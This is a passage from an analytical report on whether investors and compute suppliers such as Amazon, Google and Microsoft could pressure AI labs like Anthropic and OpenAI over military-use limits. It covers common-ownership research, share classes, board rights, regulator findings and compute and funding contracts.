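Backus and colleagues also simulated ways to restore competition. Breaking up the large fund managers barely changed the average profit weight. Adding a competitor that shared no owners with the existing firms did far more to keep prices down. Similarly, an AI company with none of Anthropic's or OpenAI's investors would have no reason to leave a military contract to either of them.

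### Influence without instructions

Fund managers rarely tell airlines what to charge, and the employee who sets a fare may not know who owns the company. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2022) describes how common ownership could still keep prices higher. In the paper's model, a chief executive whose pay depends heavily on performance works harder to make the company efficient, which lowers its prices and hurts competitors. An investor that also owns shares in those competitors therefore has less reason to insist on performance pay, so the executive makes less effort and prices stay higher.

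They tested the part about pay on US public companies between 1992 and 2019. Their main measure was how much richer a chief executive would become if the company's value doubled, divided by the executive's annual pay. An increase in common ownership from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 10.5% reduction in this measure.

Common ownership might be correlated with another factor that affects pay, so Antón and colleagues also studied what happens when a company joins the S&P 500. Index funds then buy more of its shares. Many of these funds already own its competitors in the index, so they now have more to lose if those competitors take its customers. The competitors' own shareholders stay the same. After a company joined the index, the pay of its competitors' chief executives became less sensitive to performance. This change grew over time, and there was no sign of it before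 the company joined.

All of this can happen without investors arranging it. Designing a good pay contract takes effort, and in the model an investor with enough money in competitors does not make that effort. At a lab, this neglect might protect a limit on military use, because executives under less pressure to raise profits would be freer to turn down military work they object to, though also to take on unprofitable military work they believe in.

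In *Who's Paying Attention?*, Gilje, Gormley and Levit (2019) doubt that very diversified investors notice enough to affect managers' incentives much. For each investor, they multiply its stake in one firm by its stake in a second firm and by the chance that it notices whether the first firm's decisions helped its whole portfolio. They assume this chance is higher when the first firm makes up more of the investor's portfolio. Voting records support this assumption, since investors were more likely to depart from the recommendations of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, at companies that made up more of their portfolios.

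If every investor paid full attention, managers' incentive to consider the average other firm would have risen by 2,937% between 1980 and 2012, or about thirtyfold. Allowing for inattention, Gilje and colleagues put the rise between 162% and 1,301%. They also calculated that BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors would have reduced the incentive for 39% to 56% of pairs of companies, because many companies became a smaller part of a larger portfolio. This calls into question the airline study's treatment of the purchase as an increase in common ownership. Backus and colleagues object that the attention measure doesn't account for how managers weigh their own firm's profit against another firm's, so it cannot show what they would do when they have to choose between the two.

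Amazon is attentive to its stake in Anthropic. Amazon's top executives can overlook its defense revenue much more easily, although the people who run that business presumably think about it every day. If attention works as Gilje and colleagues suppose, Amazon's senior management would worry more about Anthropic's value than about the military contracts.

### Fund managers who vote with their customers

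Many American companies hire a mutual fund company to run their employees' retirement plan. The same fund company often owns shares in its client and votes on proposals that the client's executives oppose. Since those executives can move the retirement plan elsewhere, the fund company has a reason to vote with them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring mutual funds to disclose their votes, which allowed researchers to check whether fund companies favored their clients.

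Davis and Kim (2007), in *Business ties and proxy voting by mutual funds*, found that fund companies with more business from corporate retirement plans supported management more often overall. But they were no more likely to support management at a client than at a company that gave them no business. Davis and Kim had only the first year of disclosed votes and looked at just six kinds of shareholder proposal.

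*Ties that Bind*, by Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, reached a different conclusion. It covered 171,473 votes by the 29 largest fund companies on 17,618 proposals from 2003 to 2011, enough to follow how one fund company voted at one client as the business between them changed. When the outcome was fairly close, having some retirement business with a client instead of none raised support for management by more than 12%. The paper found this effect only on shareholder proposals, which executives cannot withdraw or rewrite as they can their own.

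The timing suggests that clients were applying pressure, because retirement business predicted later votes for management but those votes did not predict later business. Cvijanović and colleagues note that this does not establish which caused which.

*Asset Manager Co-employment* (Chuah, Joseph and van der Kroft, 2026) studies executives who work for a company and a fund manager at the same time, for example by sitting on the fund manager's board. It identifies 265 such ties between 2010 and 2021. Once a tie existed, the fund manager voted with the company's management 6.8 percentage points more often. Fund managers showed no such favoritism before the tie began, which makes it less likely that they hire executives from companies they already admire. After a tie formed, the company moved an average of $246.7 million more of its pension money to the fund manager, worth roughly $1.2 million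 a year in fees.

These results need some caution because the paper is an early draft, and it gives the number of affected proposals as 5,441 in one place and 3,145 in another. Chuah and colleagues also expected fund managers with ties to increase their support for proposals in the closest votes, but found no general increase.

All these fund managers have a much sharper conflict of interest than Amazon does, because the shares they vote belong mostly to their savers, while Amazon owns its Anthropic shares outright and bears any loss in their value itself. In the data that Cvijanović and colleagues used, the median fund company's holding in a company was $11.5 million. If a bad vote reduces the value of that holding by 1%, the savers lose $115,000, but a fund company that charges them 0.5% a year loses only $575 in annual fees. By comparison, among clients that paid for retirement services,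 the median paid $220,000 a year.

The customer's identity also matters. In the pension research, fund companies voted shares in the same companies that could take business away from them. Anthropic is a very large customer of Amazon, so in the closest parallel Amazon would side with Anthropic's managers. But the Pentagon is also an Amazon customer, and if Cvijanović and colleagues are right, customers can get help from a shareholder in a dispute they care about. Amazon would have to decide which customer it would rather keep, and Anthropic spends far more with it.

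### What founders do about strategic investors

A company that invests in a start-up often wants more than a financial return. In *A theory of strategic venture investing*, Hellmann (2002) modeled when a founder should accept such a company's money. The founder should accept if the start-up's product complements the investor's, so that each helps the other sell. If the start-up's product would take a modest amount of business from the investor's, the founder does better with an independent venture capital firm. If it would take a lot, the best choice is a syndicate of investors who share the deal.

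Suppose a corporate investor owns 20% of a start-up and could add $10 million to the start-up's value by helping to sell its product. The investor would gain $2 million on its stake. If the start-up's success would also cost the investor $3 million of profit on its own products, the investor will withhold the help, and the other shareholders will miss out on $8 million. If the start-up's success would instead bring the investor another $3 million, the investor will help, even if that costs it up to $5 million.

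Claude complements Amazon's cloud but competes with its Nova models. A limit on military use makes Claude less useful to Amazon's cloud business, since Amazon has less to offer its defense customers, but it doesn't make Claude compete more strongly with Nova. So the limit might make Amazon less eager to help Anthropic grow, without giving it a new reason to hold Anthropic back.

Masulis and Nahata, in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, examined what founders agreed to. They chose start-ups that had raised money from established companies and then gone public, because companies have to disclose their directors and large shareholders when they list. The corporate investors were potential competitors of the start-ups in 45% of cases. A founder might want a competitor's money if it came quickly or if the competitor's famous name would reassure customers. Competitors also paid more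 per share, so founders gave up less of the company for the same amount of money.

Start-up founders gave less power to corporate investors that competed with them. Masulis and Nahata found that corporate investors with complementary products held a larger fraction of the board seats than competitors did, after allowing for the size of their investments and shareholdings. When the investor was a competitor, the start-up's insiders kept more of the seats. Founders were also wary of letting any corporate investor lead the financing. Corporate investors that did lead got a board seat in about 70% of deals, while traditional venture capital firms that led almost always got one.

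Anthropic's arrangement looks similar, since Amazon and Google both compete with it and hold shares without ordinary votes. Masulis and Nahata found evidence that founders saw a danger in such investors and bargained to reduce it. This is much weaker evidence of how often the danger is real, because a start-up ruined by a strategic investor would probably never have gone public and so would be missing from their sample. Limiting board seats also protects a company less if it depends on the investor for computing power.

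A strategic investor may also affect what a company tells the public. *Strategic Shareholders and IPO Disclosure*, a University of Maryland thesis on start-ups that went public between 1996 and 2014, found that those with corporate investors were more likely to redact important information from their prospectuses. The author argues that disclosure could harm the corporate investor's business as well as the start-up's. Corporate investors may also choose start-ups with more secrets to protect. The finding is relevant to safety governance because labs also decide how much to publish about their models' risks.

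Comparing labs that share an investor would raise the same selection problem. Leccese, who studies venture capital firms that back competing start-ups, separates an investor's influence on its existing start-ups from what it learns by owning them, which may help it choose better ones later. If Anthropic and OpenAI adopted similar military policies, Amazon's stakes in both would not show that it had influenced either, because Amazon might prefer to invest in labs with that kind of policy.

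### The missing evidence on safety policy

These researchers measured fares, pay, votes, board seats and redactions, but none measured whether an investor changed a company's safety policy. The closest result is from Chuah and colleagues, who studied how fund managers' ties to executives affected their votes. The effect was largest on environmental and social proposals, which shareholders use to ask a company to change how it treats the public. Support for management on these proposals rose by 14.3 percentage points. The study did not measure what the companies did after the votes.

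A convincing study of safety policy would need a case where an investor's interests change but the company's own circumstances don't, similar to the S&P 500 test that Antón and colleagues used. For example, if Amazon won a large defense contract for reasons unrelated to Anthropic, a researcher could check whether Anthropic's usage policy became looser over the next year. But one such case would prove little, and there are only a few leading labs to study, while the airline researchers had over a million observations. In 2026 the Pentagon was also pressuring Anthropic directly, so if Anthropic had given way, its decision alone would not have shown whether an investor influenced it.

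## Votes, board seats and information rights

Azar and colleagues had to assume that owning part of an airline gives investors influence over its managers. At the AI labs, legal documents set out part of the link between ownership and influence. A lab's charter specifies who elects the directors, and its contracts with investors may add vetoes, board seats or information rights.

Shareholders don't vote on usage policies, so an investor can't use ordinary shareholder rights to remove a limit on military use. The closest right is electing directors, who can replace the chief executive with someone who will drop the limit, and a chief executive who knows this may drop it before that happens.

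A veto lets an investor block a particular step, such as a merger or the creation of new stock that ranks above its own, but it doesn't let the investor remove an existing limit. However, a lab that badly needs the investor's consent may offer a concession in return, even one unrelated to that step.

A board observer attends meetings and usually reads the directors' papers, but doesn't vote. Information rights entitle an investor to see accounts, budgets and sometimes technical details. Consultation rights require the lab to discuss certain decisions with the investor beforehand. An investor with any of these may learn that the lab is about to refuse a military request while there is still time to object.

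The US government considers these weaker rights when it reviews foreign investments for national security. The National Venture Capital Association's model investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025) lists the rights that matter in those reviews, including an observer seat, access to private technical information and involvement in a company's decisions other than by voting shares. Amazon and Google are American, so the reviews don't cover their stakes, but the list is a fair guide to how an investor without votes can still matter.

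### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of Anthropic common stock, only one of which the company offered to the public. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's prospectus.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
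| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' Class F stock is a single share whose votes rise and fall with everyone else's. If Class A holders have 9 billion votes, the Class F share has about 9.04 billion, so the founders keep their majority even if the company issues more Class A stock.

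As Zinner explains, the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders can fill all three seats on their own. The trust elects the other four, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Because of the founders' share, Amazon and Google couldn't elect a director against the founders' wishes even if they held ordinary voting Class A stock. Amazon's 14.6% of the company would then carry about 7.3% of the general vote, and Google's 13.4% about 6.7%, for a combined 14%.

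Nvidia and Microsoft are in the same position with the shares they bought at the listing. According to Zinner, all seven companies in the private sale received Class N stock. Microsoft's purchase was also tiny. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts it at $1 billion, or 0.09% of Anthropic, based on the final prospectus.

Lichtenberg compares these non-voting stakes to the one Microsoft took when it rescued Apple in 1997. As part of that deal, Apple agreed to make Microsoft's web browser the default on its computers. Microsoft was able to change a rival's product without voting shares because it negotiated the change as a term of the rescue.

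### What Class N holders can still do

Delaware law gives non-voting stockholders a vote in a few situations, whatever the charter provides. The main one is a charter amendment that would worsen the powers, preferences or special rights of their class. Such an amendment fails unless a majority of the class approves it in a separate vote.

Amazon and Google have by far the largest known holdings of Class N, so together they could probably block such an amendment. For instance, Anthropic would likely need their approval to remove the rule that Class N turns into voting stock when its holder sells it.

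Holders of non-voting stock have only a narrow right to a class vote. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on amendments at Fox and Snap that shielded the companies' officers from some lawsuits. Holders of non-voting stock argued that they deserved a class vote because they were losing the right to sue. The court disagreed because that right belonged to every stockholder, not specifically to their class. On that reasoning, Class N holders have no veto over changes that affect all of Anthropic's stockholders alike, and they have none over its usage policy.

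Investors can also sue the directors of a listed public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. A stockholder needs only $2 million of stock to do so, and non-voting stock counts. Amazon has $161 billion of it. But because the law protects informed and disinterested decisions, a board that had properly discussed a limit on military use would probably win.

Delaware also lets stockholders inspect certain company records, including board minutes, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating suspected misconduct. Learning a competitor's plans is not a proper purpose.

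Finally, Amazon could sell its shares. Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer would get votes that Amazon did not have. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would have roughly 9% of the general vote. Other Class A holders' share of the vote would shrink, while the founders would still have 50.1%.

Selling could also hurt Anthropic by lowering the share price, and with it the value of employees' stock. But as with other threats, Amazon would bear part of the damage, since a 2% fall in the shares would cost it about $3.2 billion. A company like Microsoft has much less to lose, so its threat to sell would be more believable, but it would also worry Anthropic much less.

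### Amazon's 12% cap and its 14.6% stake

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon caps its stake at 12%. A month later, the final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6%, which appears to contradict this.

Cape Fear Advisors explains that the cap limits how many of Amazon's convertible notes can convert at any one time. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing. Notes for another 1.55 billion shares remain, and they will convert at the end of a quarter if there is room under the cap. Otherwise, Anthropic will repay them in cash when they fall due.

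Excluding the shares from the newly converted notes, Amazon had 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4% of the 13.22 billion in issue after the listing. If the 12% cap used that total and counted all of Amazon's stock, no notes could have converted, so the contract must count shares differently.

A broader total would fit better. Cape Fear Advisors adds up every share that Anthropic might have to issue, including employees' options and Amazon's remaining notes, and gets 18.14 billion. Without those notes, the total is 16.59 billion, and Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 11.7% of it. The contract probably uses a similar count.

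The cap gives Anthropic little protection against Amazon because Amazon can waive it, though it chose not to for the listing. But waiving the cap wouldn't give Amazon control, because the new shares would all be Class N.

Google also has a contractual ownership ceiling of 15%, according to court documents reported by Fortune (2026). The agreement for Google's purchase at the listing had a similar safeguard. If the purchase had taken Google over an ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and put the rest of its money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic would have received the same amount of money but owed part of it to Google as debt. A ceiling like this limits Google's ownership but not Anthropic's dependence on Google.

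### Who sits on Anthropic's board

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) names the company's directors as of October 7, six weeks before the listing, and none of them is from Amazon or Google. Some press reports have mistakenly placed Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on the board.

At that time the ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had not yet filled a fourth seat. The remaining director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, held a seat that belonged to investors with voting preferred stock.

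Under earlier versions of the charter, decisions listed in a confidential agreement needed the approval of either the director in Razavi's seat or 61% of the board. By October the charter had dropped this rule. Certain investors still received protection against dilution when Anthropic issued some kinds of stock that the director had refused to approve.

The listing made all three board seats that the trust does not control subject to the general vote, which the founders control. An Amazon executive can therefore join the board only if the founders or the trustees choose that person.

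Google did not have an observer either, at least in early 2025. According to Allocations, a company that runs investment funds, court disclosures from that time showed that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic but had no board seat, observer rights or voting control.

A start-up's investors usually get their information rights from an investors' rights agreement. Anthropic filed one with its prospectus, along with five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The venture industry's standard form, NVCA (2024), mainly gives investors the right to receive certain information from the company and the right to make it register their shares so that they can sell them to the public. The information rights normally end when the company lists, because it then has to publish its accounts. The registration rights normally continue, so on standard terms a listed company's agreement mostly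 helps its investors sell their shares.

Commercial contracts can also contain information rights, which don't end when a company goes public. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of its agreements with suppliers, including the revenue targets on which Google's money depends and the amounts of computing capacity on which Amazon's depends. US securities rules allow this for terms that a company keeps private and considers immaterial. The known redactions concern prices and quantities, which are ordinary trade secrets. But readers of the public versions can't rule out that a supplier has a right to advance notice of policy changes.

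### What Microsoft had at OpenAI

Microsoft's rights at OpenAI are better documented because Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent over a year investigating them. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) draws on the two companies' contracts and internal documents, although the published version omits many details at the companies' request.

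From 2019, Microsoft had the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. It never used the right, and the companies left it out of their new agreements in January 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. Microsoft kept some vetoes, mostly the kind that protect any financial investor. OpenAI also had to give Microsoft certain information about its technology, and senior people at the two companies were in regular contact.

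None of this gave Microsoft a say when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on November 17, 2023. The directors did not consult Microsoft, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered a job to any of them who wanted one. On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a largely new board, and both changes took effect on November 29.

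The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events." It found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft also had some involvement in choosing the new directors. Altman passed on its views about the proposed board, though the CMA did not consider them decisive.

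This is the clearest known case of a cloud investor helping to reverse a decision by a lab's board, and Microsoft's shareholder rights had almost nothing to do with it. Microsoft could offer hundreds of people jobs at once, along with the computers they needed to continue their work, which few financial investors could have done. The episode is weaker evidence that an investor could force a lab to accept military work its staff opposed, because Microsoft was supporting a chief executive whom the staff wanted back.

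In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It gave this up in July 2024, while the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was still investigating the partnership. If Microsoft had had an observer in November 2023, it would presumably have had more than an hour's warning that the board was removing Sam Altman, unless the directors had met without the observer.

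Microsoft's ordinary vetoes may have been more useful. When OpenAI wanted to reorganize as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the plan to gain more influence elsewhere. The CMA described the right as a type of financial investor protection and said the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence. The published decision doesn't identify the right or what Microsoft wanted.

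OpenAI has since completed that reorganization. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the new company's directors, so Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia can't use their shares to elect any.

### How the British regulator judged influence

British merger law recognizes three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which an investor usually has through a majority of the votes. The second is de facto control, where the investor can determine the company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can affect policy without determining it. The Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives an investor any of these or moves it from a lower level to a higher one.

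The CMA considers supply contracts and loans as well as votes and board seats when it decides which level applies. In AI cases, it asks whether commitments to buy computing power, distribution agreements or hopes of future collaboration make a lab dependent on its partner. An investor with no votes could therefore have material influence.

Microsoft admitted during the CMA's investigation that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this influence, but in September 2024 it told the CMA that Microsoft had power over five inputs critical to its business and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. By then OpenAI was seeking looser terms from Microsoft, which gave it a reason to emphasize Microsoft's power.

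The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI, based mainly on its funding, its supply of computing and its rights over OpenAI's technology. In discussing those rights, the CMA described a collaboration that OpenAI proposed in early 2023 with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. OpenAI approached Microsoft about the collaboration, which did not go ahead. But Microsoft appears to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. The CMA did not find de facto control, because OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests, for example by finding new investors, arranging computing from other suppliers and pursuing business with other companies.

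The CMA had no new merger to review because Microsoft's control over OpenAI had not risen to a higher level. It could no longer review how Microsoft first acquired influence in 2019, because the legal deadline had passed. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* quoted the CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, warning that the decision should not be read as "a clean bill of health." It also reported that critics connected the outcome to political pressure on the regulator. Whether or not they were right, the finding of influence went against Microsoft's interests, and Microsoft had conceded the basic point.

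The finding concerns OpenAI's commercial policy, which the CMA defines as the company's behavior in the market, including its strategic direction. A decision to refuse military customers would arguably count. But every example of influence that the CMA openly describes involves funding, computing, product partnerships or Altman's return. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products, and nothing in the published decision contradicts this.

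The CMA reached different results on Anthropic's two big investors. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership because Anthropic's British revenue was below the £70 million threshold and the two companies' combined share of the relevant markets was below 25%. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. News reports that the regulator "cleared" Amazon can wrongly suggest that it found no such influence.

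The CMA did reach a view on Google, concluding in November 2024 that it had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares, and Anthropic remained free to buy computing from other companies and sell its models through them. The CMA had reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, a case that the law firm Weil treats as the source of the regulator's framework for AI partnerships.

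Both Anthropic decisions are now out of date. Google has since invested far more, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic would also have trouble arguing today that it is too small to review. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and even 1% of that from British customers would exceed the current threshold of £100 million.

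## Compute contracts, staged funding and sales channels

The CMA based its finding about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI mainly on funding, computing and technology rights, none of which depends on voting rights. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so whatever leverage they have must come from similar dealings. They rent computing capacity to Anthropic, have promised it money on certain conditions, and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. An investor could threaten to withhold any of these. How seriously the lab takes the threat depends on how long it would need to find a replacement and how much the investor would lose by carrying it out.

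### The American study of AI partnerships

While the CMA was investigating Microsoft, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 it ordered all five companies to hand over their contracts and to explain the reasons for each investment, the regular meetings between the partners and the investor's influence over the lab's decisions. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The companies sent documents until September 2024. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents its staff's findings, with many names and details blacked out to protect trade secrets.

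The staff found that the cloud companies had rights to consultation, some control, and exclusive or preferential treatment, but that these rights varied a lot between partnerships. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

One cloud company wrote that it had sought "parity" on several points, including the terms of service and the regions where a model was available. Parity on terms of service comes closer to usage policy than anything else in the published study. If a lab accepted looser military terms on a rival's cloud, an investor with a right to parity could demand the same terms for its own military customers, but not terms that the lab had refused to everyone.

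The staff also worried about the labs' dependence on their investors' clouds. The labs had promised to spend much of the money they raised on those clouds, and moving to another cloud is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later. Much of the difficulty is that software written for one company's chips often has to be rewritten for another's.

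Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in its announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in." Commissioner Ferguson and one colleague agreed with only part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The staff stressed that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. The published version describes no case of a cloud company using its rights to change a lab's safety decisions, though the redactions could conceal one.

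### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

The contracts in that study are small compared with current ones. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, and it now owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion as of early November. Google accounts for 13.5% of that, Amazon for 12.3% and Microsoft for 5%.

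Anthropic has also signed $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes another large contract, with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The table compares the terms of the four big contracts for computing capacity.

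| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or in part if capacity doesn't arrive |
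| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after a first period that ends in early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimum payments whether or not it uses the computers. If Amazon pressed it over military policy, Anthropic could not move its work elsewhere without paying two suppliers for it. The contract also restrains Amazon, because shutting off the computers to win an argument about usage policy would probably be a breach that releases Anthropic from the rest of the $110 billion.

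That assumes the contract gives Amazon no right to suspend service. Cloud contracts often let the provider suspend a customer for legal reasons, and a government sanction might qualify. Outsiders can't check Amazon's contract, because the 33 exhibits that Rijo lists from the October filing include financing agreements and a chip lease but no cloud contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

SpaceXAI has a much clearer right to leave, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has arrived. That is roughly $37 billion a year, compared with an average of $34 billion a year for the three cloud minimums combined. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI and is a large military contractor, but it was not among the suppliers that bought shares at the listing. The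 supplier best able to end its contract over a military dispute is therefore not one of the large shareholders that critics usually worry about.

Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's computers would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The estimate covers duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service. Anthropic could afford that, but it would also have to find replacement computers.

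### How quickly Anthropic could move

Anthropic is better prepared to change computing suppliers than OpenAI was in 2019. It already runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, and its prospectus describes all this computing as "a single, fungible pool." Using TPUs also ties Anthropic less closely to Google's cloud than it once did. The FTC staff wrote that customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, but Anthropic has since agreed to buy TPU capacity from several providers.

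Adaptable software helps only if other computers are available, though. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic can cancel whatever Microsoft fails to deliver, but would then have to find replacement computers elsewhere. Since deliveries slip for ordinary reasons, Anthropic would also have trouble proving that a supplier had delayed one on purpose.

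Nobody outside the two companies knows what share of Anthropic's computing comes from Amazon. Suppose it is a quarter, Amazon cuts it off, and Anthropic needs six months to replace it. Anthropic would lose an eighth of a year's computing capacity. If sales fell in proportion, it would lose about $8.5 billion in revenue, assuming sales otherwise continued at the third-quarter pace of $17 billion a quarter.

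Amazon would give up about $5.5 billion in payments over the same six months and might lose the rest of the contract. If Anthropic's shares fell 10%, Amazon would lose another $16 billion on its stake. Amazon's known defense revenue is far smaller than these losses, so Anthropic's managers would have good reason to think Amazon was bluffing.

A supplier could more realistically put pressure on Anthropic through capacity it has not yet secured. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more than it has signed for. Anthropic and Google signed their current contract in March 2026 and kept amending it through October. Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the first public filing to $121.3 billion a week later. During such talks, a supplier can decide how much new capacity to offer, at what price and how soon, without breaching a contract.

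OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has not published a prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts across the two labs, which implies about $138 billion from OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so OpenAI may be freer than Anthropic to leave its contracts, or more tightly bound to them.

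### Money that arrives in stages

Zinner reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bills were roughly double its revenue in early 2025. Anthropic needed investors' money to pay them. A year later, the bills were 55% of revenue. An investor's power to delay a payment therefore gave it much more leverage in 2025 than it would now, but several suppliers still have that power.

Google agreed in March 2026 to provide up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request until the end of 2030. The money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and partly on conditions in certain compute agreements with other companies. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. Google's purchase of shares at the listing reduced the remaining commitment to $10 billion.

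In April, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on a computing capacity milestone under the companies' commercial agreements. Amazon presumably has to build much of that capacity, so a delay in its construction might postpone both the capacity and the money. AMD has a similar arrangement, with up to $2.5 billion left to pay as it delivers chips and Anthropic puts them to use.

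Amazon's older convertible notes, which carry no interest, stood at $6.2 billion in the October filing. When they fall due, Amazon can recover what Anthropic owes by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. This protects Amazon well as a lender, but it does not let Amazon demand the money early.

Broadcom's financing, by contrast, gives Anthropic no cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Under an agreement for up to $42 billion, Anthropic can pay that rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo explains that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt every quarter.

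On $1 billion of notes, Anthropic would owe about $93 million in interest after a year at the normal rate and $136 million at the higher one. If it somehow issued all $42 billion during a breach, the higher rate would cost it an extra $1.8 billion in the first year. That is less than 3% of annual revenue at the third-quarter pace, so the penalty alone would not force a change of policy. Losing the right to pay in notes would hurt more, because Anthropic would then have to pay the rent in cash.

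### Whether the conditions reach military policy

The known conditions concern revenue, computing capacity and rent. None mentions Anthropic's usage policy or a government sanction. Google and Amazon agreed to these terms in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was already public. That was an obvious time for either company to ask for a say over military limits in return for its money.

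A sanction could still affect the funding indirectly. The supply-chain risk designation threatened to cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales, and a large enough loss would make it miss a revenue target. Google could then defer its money without taking any position on autonomous weapons. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't work out how large the loss would have to be. Whether a sanction could start a Breach Period under Broadcom's notes depends on how the agreement defines a breach. Loan agreements commonly require a borrower to obey the law, but a designation doesn't by itself mean Anthropic has broken it.

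The redactions could also hide a condition about usage policy, but this is less likely. Anthropic is allowed to redact only immaterial terms, and a supplier's right to withhold billions of dollars over military policy would be hard to call immaterial, especially after the designation.

Even the list of suppliers is incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name Akamai in its prospectus.

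### How a military customer reaches Claude

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude on platforms that offer many companies' models. Rijo reports that Anthropic pays them fees on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic generally has its own contract with the customer, while the cloud company provides the computers.

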